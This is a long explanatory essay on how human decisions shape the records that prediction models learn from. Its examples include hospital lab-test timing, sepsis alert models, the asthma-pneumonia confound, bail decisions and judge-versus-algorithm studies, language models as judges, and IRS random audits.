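Diagnosis codes can mislead in a similar way. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, point out that the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor diagnosed the disease, not the day it began. They also cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. A model trained on those records could easily treat that increase as a rise in depression itself.

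### The doctor's suspicion as a hidden input

Agniel and colleagues used the laboratory test records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 to try to predict who would be alive three years later. For each kind of test, they compared how well the result predicted survival with how well the timing of the doctor's order did (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test). For 174 kinds of test, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. The timing was more informative than the result for 118 of the 174.

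Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 a.m. test were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count from a 4 p.m. test. The survival rate was 85.4% for those with normal 4 a.m. results, compared with 93.0% for those with abnormally low 4 p.m. results and 91.4% for those with abnormally high ones. Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient.

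In the heart attack study, doctors had private information that never reached the model. Here some of it does, because a doctor who is worried by how a patient looks may not write that down but will order a test, and the order goes into the record. Agniel and colleagues therefore object to treating these patterns as noise. They are right for some purposes, such as forecasting how many beds a hospital will need, where doctors' worries are useful information.

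A high risk score that merely reflects a doctor's decision to order a test is much less useful to that doctor. The score also depends on hospital routine. If a hospital began drawing blood from every inpatient at 4 a.m., the hour of the test would no longer indicate risk, even though the patients' health had not changed. Training the model on more of the old records would only strengthen its reliance on the hour.

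Some developers now measure how much their models depend on such patterns. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses that estimate how much the pattern of testing contributes to the model's predictions.

### Sepsis alerts

A model's dependence on doctors' suspicions matters most when the model is meant to warn them. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, a regression that repeatedly scored each patient's risk during a hospital stay. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe because they already suspect an infection.

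*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the predictions made late in a patient's illness.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
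| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis, an alert that was right 5% of the time gave doctors almost no information. Researchers had usually tested such models as in the second row, counting a prediction as early if it came before the patient met the criteria. But in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had already ordered a relevant test or treatment by then. The headline of the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes the problem well.

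The 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and the model produced a new score every 20 minutes. A patient without sepsis could stay for days and have hundreds of chances at a high score, while half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours. Results elsewhere were better. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and TechTarget reports a mean of 0.65 from a review by researchers at Northwell Health.

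Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before doctors acted. In Michigan, the AUC before doctors acted was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the old model, though the two studies covered different years and defined sepsis differently.

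The new version therefore does much more than echo doctors. When it caught a case, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on the health system. But it also raises many false alarms. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

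The label also depends on doctors. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case and the model flagged it, the study would have recorded a false alarm. The heart attack study avoided this problem by looking for later deaths and late diagnoses among the patients whom doctors had not tested.

### Old diagnoses counted as new ones

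Medical event models can get credit for predicting diseases that a patient already has, much as sepsis models got credit for predictions that came after doctors had acted. Once someone has diabetes, doctors record it at visit after visit. Suppose that 100 visits include a diabetes code, and that in 95 of them the code was already in the patient's record. A program that only copied old codes forward would correctly predict diabetes at 95% of those visits without predicting any new cases.

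Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, ran into this problem with a model that predicts everything doctors will record at a patient's next visit. Their data covered 1.29 million patients from NYU Langone, the hospital system that developed NYUTron and Lang1. To separate warnings from repetition, they defined an on-time rate. This is the share of correctly flagged patients whom the model flagged for the disease no later than their first recorded diagnosis.

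They also changed the training to give repeated codes less weight. If a code has already appeared c times in a patient's history, its weight in the model's penalty becomes δᶜ, subject to a minimum. With δ = 0.5, a code that has appeared three times counts an eighth as much as a new one. This raised the on-time rate but made the model worse at predicting codes overall. A follow-up, *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026), found that the strongest setting nearly doubled the on-time rate for heart attacks but lowered the score across all events, old and new. A developer who chose the model with the best overall score would have got fewer early warnings.

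Down-weighting repeats in training looks less important under a stricter test. Gao and colleagues measured how well the model predicted seven diseases after excluding patients who already had the disease or developed it within a year. Two years ahead, the average AUC was 0.780 with moderate down-weighting and 0.772 without it. Five years ahead, the figures were 0.752 and 0.751. Because these differences are small, most of the remedy is to change how the model is scored.

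Several teams now score their models this way. Comet's tests on six uncommon diseases counted only first occurrences, and *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) defines for 11 diseases which patients are still at risk and what counts as a new case. Even then, a poor choice of patients can inflate a model's score. Gao and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.910 for predicting prostate cancer two years ahead, but the sample included women. When the team repeated the test on men alone, the model still beat simple formulas based on factors such as age and number of visits.

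With old diagnoses excluded, more records still helped modestly. Training on all of the roughly 900,000 patients in the training set, instead of a tenth of them, raised the average AUC from 0.755 to 0.780 at two years and from 0.723 to 0.752 at five.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for a regression, according to a summary by Verma and Gill (2021). But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

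*Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that this pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered people with both asthma and pneumonia at high risk, so they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read, so they chose the regression for use on patients.

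The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. It assumes that patients in the same row differ only in whether they have asthma.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **With asthma** | **All** | **1,000** | **65** | **6.5%** |
| Without asthma | Intensive | 900 | 27 | 3% |
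| Without asthma | Ordinary | 8,100 | 891 | 11% |
| **Without asthma** | **All** | **9,000** | **918** | **10.2%** |

Asthma makes death more likely under both ordinary and intensive care, yet patients with asthma die less often overall because 90% of them get intensive care. A model that uses only the information recorded on arrival will predict a 6.5% risk of death for them. If the hospital took that as a reason to give all 1,000 of them ordinary care, about 200 would die instead of 65.

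Ten times as many records would include 10,000 patients with asthma and about 650 deaths, which is still 6.5%. The margin of error would shrink from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.5. The hospital would be more confident in a figure that was still far from the 20% it needed to know.

An error like this can look like something new learned from a model, because "asthma lowers the risk" contradicts what every practitioner believes, as a real discovery would. Doctors caught this error because they knew enough about asthma to find it absurd. They might not have questioned a strange result about an obscure blood test.

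Caruana later worked on models that show each variable's contribution as a graph people can inspect and edit. The graphs revealed that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. The AAAS abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned these patterns too, and says that they are not necessarily wrong. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under normal treatment, but says that it needs repair before it can guide treatment.

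### Forecasts and treatment effects

The difference between the insurer's question and the doctor's can be written as a formula. Let x be what the hospital knows about a patient on arrival and t the care the patient then gets. A model trained on past outcomes learns

P(death | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t)

The forecast is an average of the death rates under each kind of care, weighted by how often doctors choose each one. For the asthma patients it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. The forecast holds as long as doctors keep making the same choices. A hospital that wants to change those choices needs to know the death rate under each kind of care separately.

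Giving the model the treatment as another input would work for the invented patients, who were otherwise alike, but it is not enough for real patients, because doctors send the sickest people to intensive care. Suppose that 30% of the patients in intensive care would have died under ordinary care, but only 20% did, so intensive care prevented a third of the deaths. If 11% of the less sick patients on ordinary wards died, a model without data on how sick each patient was would estimate that intensive care nearly doubled the risk of death. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when something that affects the choice of treatment also affects the outcome.

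The same goes for medical event models, which simulate the care patients usually receive. If a doctor added a drug to a patient's history and ran the simulation again, the simulated patient might get worse simply because people who take the drug are usually ill.

Even choosing patients for a care programme is partly a question about treatment effects. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes should go to the people who would benefit most, and that health systems assume these are the people with the greatest needs. But a dying patient may have great needs that extra appointments can do little about.

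A randomised trial removes confounding by assigning treatment at random. When no trial exists, epidemiologists can use records to imitate one. This method is called target trial emulation, and Miguel Hernán and James Robins have done much to develop it. Researchers first specify the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would begin and which outcome would count. They then search the records for patients who met the entry conditions, group them by the treatment they started, adjust for recorded differences between the groups, and follow everyone from the same point.

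An analysis of patient records can mislead if it counts deaths that occurred before treatment could begin. Suppose that 1,000 patients enter hospital and 100 die in the first week. On day eight, half of the remaining 900 start a drug that does nothing, and 10% of each half later die. An analyst who compares all 1,000 patients will find a death rate of 10% (45 of 450) among those who took the drug and 26% (145 of 550) among those who didn't. The drug appears to save lives because nobody who died in the first week had a chance to take it. A trial would have enrolled patients on day eight, and an emulation that also starts on day eight gives a death rate of 10% in both groups.

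Emulation can't adjust for what the records don't contain. If doctors gave the drug to patients who looked stronger, and never recorded how strong they looked, the comparison would still favour the drug. Ten times more records would again make the wrong answer more precise. A natural experiment, such as the comparison of shifts in the heart attack study, can avoid this problem.

Researchers are now trying to build treatments into the simulations. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that represent a patient's condition and how it changes. Some, such as CLARITY and MeWM, simulate how a disease would develop under different treatments and compare the results. Fan and colleagues argue that forecasting a patient's future, simulating it under a given treatment and comparing two treatments are separate abilities. Comparing treatments requires causal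 assumptions that forecasting doesn't.

There is still little evidence for the more ambitious abilities. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 publications and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most work in the field relies on past records, covers a single task or has not reached patients. Fan and colleagues also warn that better generative models make it easier to produce futures that look plausible but are clinically wrong. Developers can at least check a model against treatments whose effects randomised trials have already measured, as the Swedish ECG team did for defibrillators.

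## Courts: outcomes known for only some cases

After an arrest, an American judge decides at a bail hearing whether the defendant goes home to await trial or stays in jail. A released defendant might commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Court records show which released defendants appeared, and this provides outcome labels for their cases. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records contain no outcome for the people the judge considered most likely to miss one.

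Selective labels were also a problem in the heart attack study, but the hospital could find out whether untested patients later fell ill. A court has no way to learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty of evaluating a new system using data from the decisions researchers hope to improve.

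When outcomes are known for only some cases, the range of possible overall rates can be very wide. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, studied about 569,000 bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72% of the defendants, and 15.1% of those released failed to appear. If judges had released everyone, the share failing to appear could have been anywhere from about 11% (0.72 × 15.1%), if all the jailed defendants had appeared, to about 39% (11% + 28%), if none had.

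The jailed defendants differed from the released ones. About 79% of them had missed a court date before, compared with 41% of those released. Even defendants with identical records may differ in other ways, as the heart patients did, because judges may free some of them only when a relative promises to bring them to court.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York's records to test whether a model could make better bail decisions than the judges. Their model added up the results of many decision trees. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, says bail suits such studies because judges must by law consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A sentencing judge also has to consider what punishment is appropriate, and a forecast can't determine that.

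In New York, which judge hears a case is close to random within a given courtroom and shift. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' cases show how some defendants a strict judge would have jailed behave when free.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each hear 1,000 cases.

| Who goes to jail | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
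| Lenient judge's choices | 100 | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge's choices | 200 | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judge's choices plus the model's 100 | 200 | 800 | 90 |

The strict judge jailed 100 more people and had 23 fewer missed court dates. The model can rank the 900 people whom the lenient judge released and pick out the 100 with the highest predicted risk. The records show how many of those 100 missed court. If 45 did, jailing them as well would have left 90 missed dates, about 20% fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

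The gain could also be used to jail fewer people. If 23 of the 46 riskiest people missed court, adding only those 46 to the people in jail would have reduced the number who missed court to 112, the same as under the strict judge. The court would have jailed 146 people instead of 200.

This comparison tests how well the model picks additional defendants to jail, but not how well it picks defendants to release. Researchers know that a released defendant couldn't have missed court if he had been jailed, but they don't know what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

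A complete release rule would free some people whom every judge jailed. *Man and machine* explains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the results for these defendants under several assumptions about what the judges had noticed beyond the record. In one simulation, the rule cut crime (the paper's term for its main outcome, failure to appear) by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the rule could achieve this while reducing racial disparities.

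The example with two judges also assumes that they are equally good at reading defendants. If the lenient judge was unusually good at spotting reliable people, she deserves some of the credit for the 90, not the model. Using many judges helps but doesn't solve the problem if lenient judges tend to be more skilled. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that the New York study had to assume that all judges had the same private information and the same priorities, and that these priorities didn't change from one defendant to the next.

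### Mistakes that private information can't excuse

Rambachan shows that, without further assumptions, no set of bail decisions can prove that a judge made a mistake. Any strange choice could reflect something the judge saw in the courtroom, or a special concern for that kind of defendant. Rambachan's test therefore assumes limits on what the judge cares about directly. One version assumes that a judge may treat defendants differently because of their race or age, but that everything else on record, such as earlier arrests, matters to the judge only because it helps predict who will miss court.

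The test also needs an estimate of how the jailed defendants would have behaved, which near-random assignment provides. In the example, between 135 and 235 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants would have missed court if all had been released. The strict judge's defendants were similar, so the same range should apply to them. Since 112 of the defendants he released missed court, between 23 and 123 of the 200 he jailed would have done so, or 11.5% to 61.5%. Without the lenient judge's cases, the range would have been 0% to 100%.

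Researchers can calculate such ranges separately for people at different levels of predicted risk. Suppose 40% of the high-risk defendants a judge released missed court, while at most 25% of the low-risk defendants she jailed would have missed it if released. If the two groups are alike in race and age, private information can't justify her choices. Even with that information, she should have released people up to some level of risk and jailed those above it, so no group she jailed should have a lower average risk than a group she released.

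Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. When judges were tested individually, between 48% and 56% failed, depending on which characteristics they could care about directly. After a correction for testing 25 judges at once, the share was 20% to 32%, so at least five judges seem to have made systematic mistakes. This is a minimum, because a judge fails only when almost no other explanation fits their decisions. When the outcome also included rearrest, at least 64% failed.

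The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. The judges treated these two groups too much alike. No judge's decisions about the middle three-fifths failed the test.

Rambachan therefore estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made mistakes, either for every defendant or only for those at the two extremes. Replacing them only at the extremes did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better, on a measure combining missed court dates with the number of people in jail. Replacing them for every defendant had mixed results, and was up to 25% worse for some ways of weighing the two harms.

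One explanation is that private information helps most in middling cases, where the record is least decisive. But the figures are the worst case the data allow, and rest on pessimistic assumptions about people whom the judges jailed and an algorithm would release. Some of the 25% loss may therefore come from these unknown outcomes rather than from the judges' skill.

The test could also count a merciful decision as a prediction error. A judge might think a mother is likely to miss court but release her anyway, because jailing her would leave her children without a parent. If the records don't mention the children, her release looks like a bad prediction. The results also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges could set bail.

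### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In many American courts, judges now see a prediction before they decide whether to jail or release a defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who heard 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions, and recommended jail for the 16% at highest risk of rearrest. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to jail and 12% of its recommendations to release.

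A judge may override an algorithm simply because she wants to release more people than it recommends. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among those released with the expected rate among the 85% of defendants with the lowest risk scores.

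Some of those low-scoring people had been in jail, so the team had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's rate of defendant misconduct against the share of these defendants the judge had released. They then extended the line through the points to a release rate of 100%. Without near-random assignment of defendants to judges, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

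With it, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this estimate is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 points rather than 6. A method that relied less on extending the line still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

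The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Given the standard error, the true share could be close to zero or more than 20%, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably which ones did better. But the differences between judges were not just luck. When the team split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. Meehl wanted roughly this kind of follow-up for clinicians in 1954. More experienced judges were no more likely to do better than the algorithm, and former police officers were less likely to.

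Good and bad judges used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg did with psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than the models of themselves, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. The better judges outperformed their models, which suggests that what they noticed outside the algorithm's data helped them more than their inconsistency hurt them.

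In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants.

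These judges had little chance to learn anything from the defendants. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes, and almost never included the prosecutor. Judges who hold longer hearings might have more useful private information, so the 90% may not apply to them.

Some information that judges have and the data lacks could easily be added to the record. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, with the court's data and finds that judges sometimes knew about crimes in other counties that the database didn't cover. One judge released a defendant on a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody elsewhere. Sharing data between counties would give a model those facts. Details that emerge only at the hearing are harder to capture. Some apparent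 disagreements were errors on forms.

Judges also respond to the risk of blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because it changed the consequences a judge could face for certain decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. A model trained on those judges' decisions might learn how their decisions vary with the election calendar.

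### Predicting a ruling and getting it right

For many legal questions, such as whether a contract was binding or a search was lawful, no later event reveals the correct answer. The records contain only the courts' decisions, so a model can learn from them what courts decide but not whether they decided correctly.

Predicting court rulings is useful in itself, for example to a lawyer advising a client whether to sue. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* describes a system that predicted with 79% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The system used the text of published judgments, where the court's summary of the facts may stress those that support its ruling, so predicting the result from the original application would probably be harder.

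In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed that the law is nothing more than a prediction of what courts will do. On that view, a perfect forecaster of rulings would know the law perfectly. The view makes sense for a lawyer but is little help to a judge on the highest court, because she would have to decide a case by predicting her own vote.

It also leaves out the possibility that the courts are wrong. A model trained on American rulings up to 1953 would probably have predicted that judges would allow racially segregated public schools, and it would have been right until the Supreme Court rejected segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* the following year. Appeals don't solve this, since a higher court's reversal is also a label recording what judges decided.

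A model trained on past rulings can learn prejudice in the same way. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found that about two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York came from judges treating people with the same risk of misconduct differently. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions would reproduce most of that difference, even if race were left out of its data, because other facts in the record are often related to race. Training it to predict missed court dates instead would avoid copying the decisions. Rearrest is a less reliable label, because it also depends on whom the police choose to arrest.

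Accurate prediction can even be a sign of poor judging. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* examines half a million US asylum decisions by 441 judges and treats early predictability as a possible measure of judicial indifference. If a model can accurately predict a judge's ruling before the hearing, the hearing may not have mattered much, and higher accuracy would then be a reason not to adopt the model's rulings.

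### Language models as judges

Researchers can ask a general language model, trained on a large amount of legal text, to rule on a case without first training it to predict a particular court's votes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent.

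The human judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make it behave more like the judges. The human evidence is thin, with about eight judges per version, and judges may respond differently to an invented defendant than to a real one in court.

A later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute showed the same pattern, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

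Posner's explanation is that the models learned the "official story" of law. Judges' opinions give formal reasons for a ruling but leave out much of what influenced the judge, so a model trained on them learns the formal reasons. A model trained on judges' votes and full descriptions of the defendants would probably learn the judges' sympathy too. So whether an AI judge resembles real judges depends partly on which part of the record it learned from.

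### Is consistency better judging?

Consistency is valuable in law because people can plan if they know which rule will apply, and defendants with similar cases get similar treatment. Sympathy, by contrast, may depend on a defendant's looks, race or accent. Someone who thinks judges should apply the law and leave exceptions to legislators can reasonably conclude that the models did better than the judges in both experiments.

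The argument that a model can outperform judges is strongest where the law supplies a fairly definite answer, as it often does when two jurisdictions' laws conflict. A model that reads the rule correctly has improved on a judge who misreads it. But consistency alone isn't evidence of correctness, since a model that always applied the wrong jurisdiction's law would be just as consistent.

Other laws are deliberately open-ended. A statute that requires "reasonable" care leaves the judge to weigh circumstances its drafters could not foresee. If researchers count every departure from the most obvious reading as an error, they will penalise judges for using discretion the law gave them. Posner points out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges.

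Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the related claim that language models can make judging more objective by supplying evidence of what a legal text means. Someone still has to choose the model, word the question and decide how much the answer should count. When a judge makes those choices, the ruling still depends on personal judgment, which may now be harder to see.

Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. By his own account, the same is true of the official reasons human judges give, so this doesn't clearly favour them. His stronger objection is that human judges belong to a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce. He also wants a human to decide close cases, which he likens to flipping a coin, "so we can argue about it." *Observing the Effects of Automating the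 Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* similarly questions whether a machine that produced the same rulings and reasons as a judge could replace the judge without other losses. For example, a losing party may care that a person who could have decided otherwise listened to the argument.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support judges rather than try to replicate everything they do. The bail studies give some reason for caution about this, because most judges who could overrule an algorithm made its decisions worse. A few judges may have used their discretion well, but researchers could detect this only because they could see whether defendants later appeared in court. Where the law provides no such outcome, researchers can't use this method to tell whether a judge's exception was wise.

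Discretion also allows the law to change. In 1954 the Supreme Court had to depart from an established doctrine, which a judge who always followed precedent could not have done. If models that imitate past rulings decided most cases, later models would learn largely from those models' rulings, and the records would contain fewer departures from precedent.

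## Tax: random audits as an answer key

A tax authority can audit returns at random, whereas a court can't release defendants at random to see who comes back. Ordinary audits have the same selective-labels problem as bail records, because staff choose people they already suspect. Random audits show what examiners would have found on everyone else's returns.

A hypothetical tax authority receives 1,000 returns from cash businesses and 1,000 from landlords. It routinely audits some cash businesses, but audits a landlord only after a tip from a tenant, and nobody enters the tips in the database.

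| Taxpayers | Returns | Underpaid | Audited | Underpayers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash businesses | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 40 |
| Landlords | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 8 |

A model trained on these audits would estimate a 40% risk for cash businesses and an 80% risk for landlords. The real risks are 30% and 20%, so the model would rank the two groups in the wrong order. If the authority moved its 100 routine audits to landlords whose tenants had not complained, it would catch about 19 underpayers instead of 40. If it instead audited 200 randomly chosen returns from each group, it would find about 60 underpayers among the cash businesses and 40 among the landlords, and a model trained on those results would rank them correctly.

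### How the American system works

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of individual returns under its National Research Program since tax year 2001. It sorts taxpayers into groups by income and the tax credits they claim, then draws returns at random within each group. Because it samples some groups more heavily than others, researchers weight each result by the number of returns it represents. If the IRS audits 1 return in 100 from one group and 1 in 10,000 from another, each audit counts for 100 returns in the first group and 10,000 in the second.

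Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit focuses on a few issues. The programme accounted for only about 2% of the returns audited for 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. It also uses them to train the Discriminant Function, or DIF, a score that helps it choose returns for ordinary audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describe DIF as a modified form of linear discriminant analysis. In its basic form, this method multiplies each entry on a return (x), such as income or a deduction, by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

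score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The weights maximise the gap between the average scores of compliant and non-compliant returns, relative to the spread of scores within each group. A high score means an audit is likely to find a significant underpayment, so the IRS is more likely to order one. In some audit programmes, examiners then read the top-ranked returns and decide which issues to pursue. The IRS keeps the details secret so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

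The IRS trains DIF on random audits, although it has far more ordinary ones. An examiner's experience comes almost entirely from ordinary audits. After 30 years, an examiner may know very well what suspicious returns tend to conceal, but will have seen few returns that nothing had flagged. Random audits therefore let a model learn from cases that examiners rarely see, even though examiners supply the labels.

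### Learning without losing revenue

Random audits take up honest people's time and bring in less money than targeted ones, so it would be useful to do without them. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by training a model on targeted audits of Italian sole proprietors and correcting statistically for how officials had chosen them. They estimated that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the model's choices would raise detected evasion by up to 39%, and the amount that taxpayers paid back by 29%.

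The second figure matters more to a treasury, because some of the evaded tax that examiners detect is never paid. Without random audits, both figures depend on how well the method accounted for what officials knew. They also cover only the officials' weakest choices, and as with the bail judges, a model that improves on those might not improve on the rest.

Henderson and colleagues, working with the IRS, tried to collect more money while still learning about all taxpayers. They treated the random audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year, a selection method used about 500 facts from each return to choose 600 returns to "audit", and the results arrived a year late. The table compares random selection, choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, and the team's own mixed method.

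| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias in estimated average underpayment | Random variation in the estimate | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The mixed method sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment and draws more from the high-risk bins, but still gives low-risk returns some chance of selection. To estimate total underpayment across all returns, it divides each audit result by that return's chance of selection. If a return had a 1-in-50 chance and the audit finds $1,000, it counts as $50,000. Over many repetitions, the return contributes $50,000 about one time in 50, which averages out to the correct $1,000.

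The unbiased estimate is very unstable, because one large underpayment on a return with a tiny chance of selection can distort the total. By these figures, the biased estimate would typically have been off by about 19% and the unbiased one by 31%. But the bias would not average out over the years, and a tax authority that had stopped random audits would struggle to measure it.

Choosing the highest predictions raised the most money, which seems to contradict the landlord example. But unlike that example, the simulation began with two years of random audits, and the model then chose every later audit from recorded facts alone, so unrecorded tips could not skew its predictions.

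### Whether people underpaid, or by how much

A tax authority with unbiased labels still has to decide what to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to compare models that predict whether a taxpayer underpaid by more than $200 with models that predict the amount underpaid. Each model selected 0.644% of taxpayers for audit, or about 1.1 million people a year. The results below come from held-out data, scaled up to the whole country.

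| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found | Audits finding no significant underpayment | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

A random forest combines many decision trees and can find patterns that a linear score misses. When it predicted whether people had underpaid, it was right far more often than the linear model but found half as much unpaid tax. It mostly selected people with low-to-middle and middle incomes, whose mistakes were easy to predict, and selected nobody from the top fifth of earners.

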